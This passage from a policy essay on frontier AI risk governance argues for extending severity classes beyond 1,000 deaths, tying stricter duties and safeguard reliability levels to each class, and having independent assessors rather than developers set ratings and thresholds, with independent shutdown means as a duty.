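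Officials can act without answering that question by attaching duties to each rating and applying the strictest duty that any rating triggers. The pandemic would then require the strongest safeguards because of its death toll, and disempowerment would require them because nobody could reverse it.

### What a new class has to change

A new severity class changes nothing if it carries the same duties as the class below it. If OpenAI had added a class for more than 1,000 deaths to the Codex framework but copied the duties from the "catastrophic" column, the improbable weapons hazard would still have needed only a management review. The new column could instead require the company to stop operations even for a hazard rated remote, and to get an independent review for one rated improbable.

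A regulator can also use the classes to set how reliable a safeguard must be. In the industrial scheme that Khlaaf and West reproduce, a SIL 1 safeguard makes an accident 10 to 100 times less likely, and a SIL 4 safeguard makes it 10,000 to 100,000 times less likely. Suppose SIL 1 is enough for a hazard that could kill 60 people. A hazard that could kill 6 million is 100,000 times larger. If it would otherwise happen as often, it must be made 1 million to 10 million times less likely to keep the expected number of deaths the same. No single safeguard in the scheme can do that, so the developer would have to combine independent safeguards, limit what the system could reach, or not deploy it.

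AI developers would have trouble proving even the smaller reductions. Khlaaf points out that many methods engineers use to gain confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, don't transfer to machine-learning models. Duties for the largest harms should therefore require things an inspector can check, such as a second way to shut the system down.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability for a given severity of harm, while a capability threshold depends on what a model can do. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

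An extended severity scale would fit into the first step. A regulator could set a maximum probability for each band of deaths, and experts could then work out which capabilities would make a model likely to exceed it. For a band of millions of deaths, the test might be whether the model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers can run that test before anyone is hurt, and the companies that made commitments in Seoul in 2024 agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Raman and colleagues caution that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line, so the capability test should leave a margin for error.

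No law requires anyone to act on the severity estimates that Saeri and colleagues report. They write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require mitigation. Their experts put most of the AI risks at or above that level under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues note that in other safety-critical industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the companies responsible.

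Voluntary promises are a weak substitute for legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. The security firm Trail of Bits told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that without such standards and thresholds, accountability practices help only to assess claims that developers have already specified (Trail of Bits' *ToB NTIA Comments*). For example, an auditor could check a company's claim that its model can't help to make a known nerve agent, but would have no claim to check about harm to millions of people if the company hadn't made one.

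If developers' duties depend on severity ratings, developers have a reason to underrate the severity of harm from their own systems. According to the AI Now Institute list, Khlaaf calls it a conflict of interest to trust companies to report the risks of their own products. An independent assessor should therefore do the rating or at least be able to overrule it. The company shouldn't choose the boundaries between severity levels either. Starr believed that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and leave decisions about them to others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

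Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to their states' AI laws in annual reports. As a first step, they could use these reports to propose a second threshold far above 50 casualties and a third for irreversible harm. Each new threshold would need its own duty, such as an independent means of shutdown that an outside inspector has tested.
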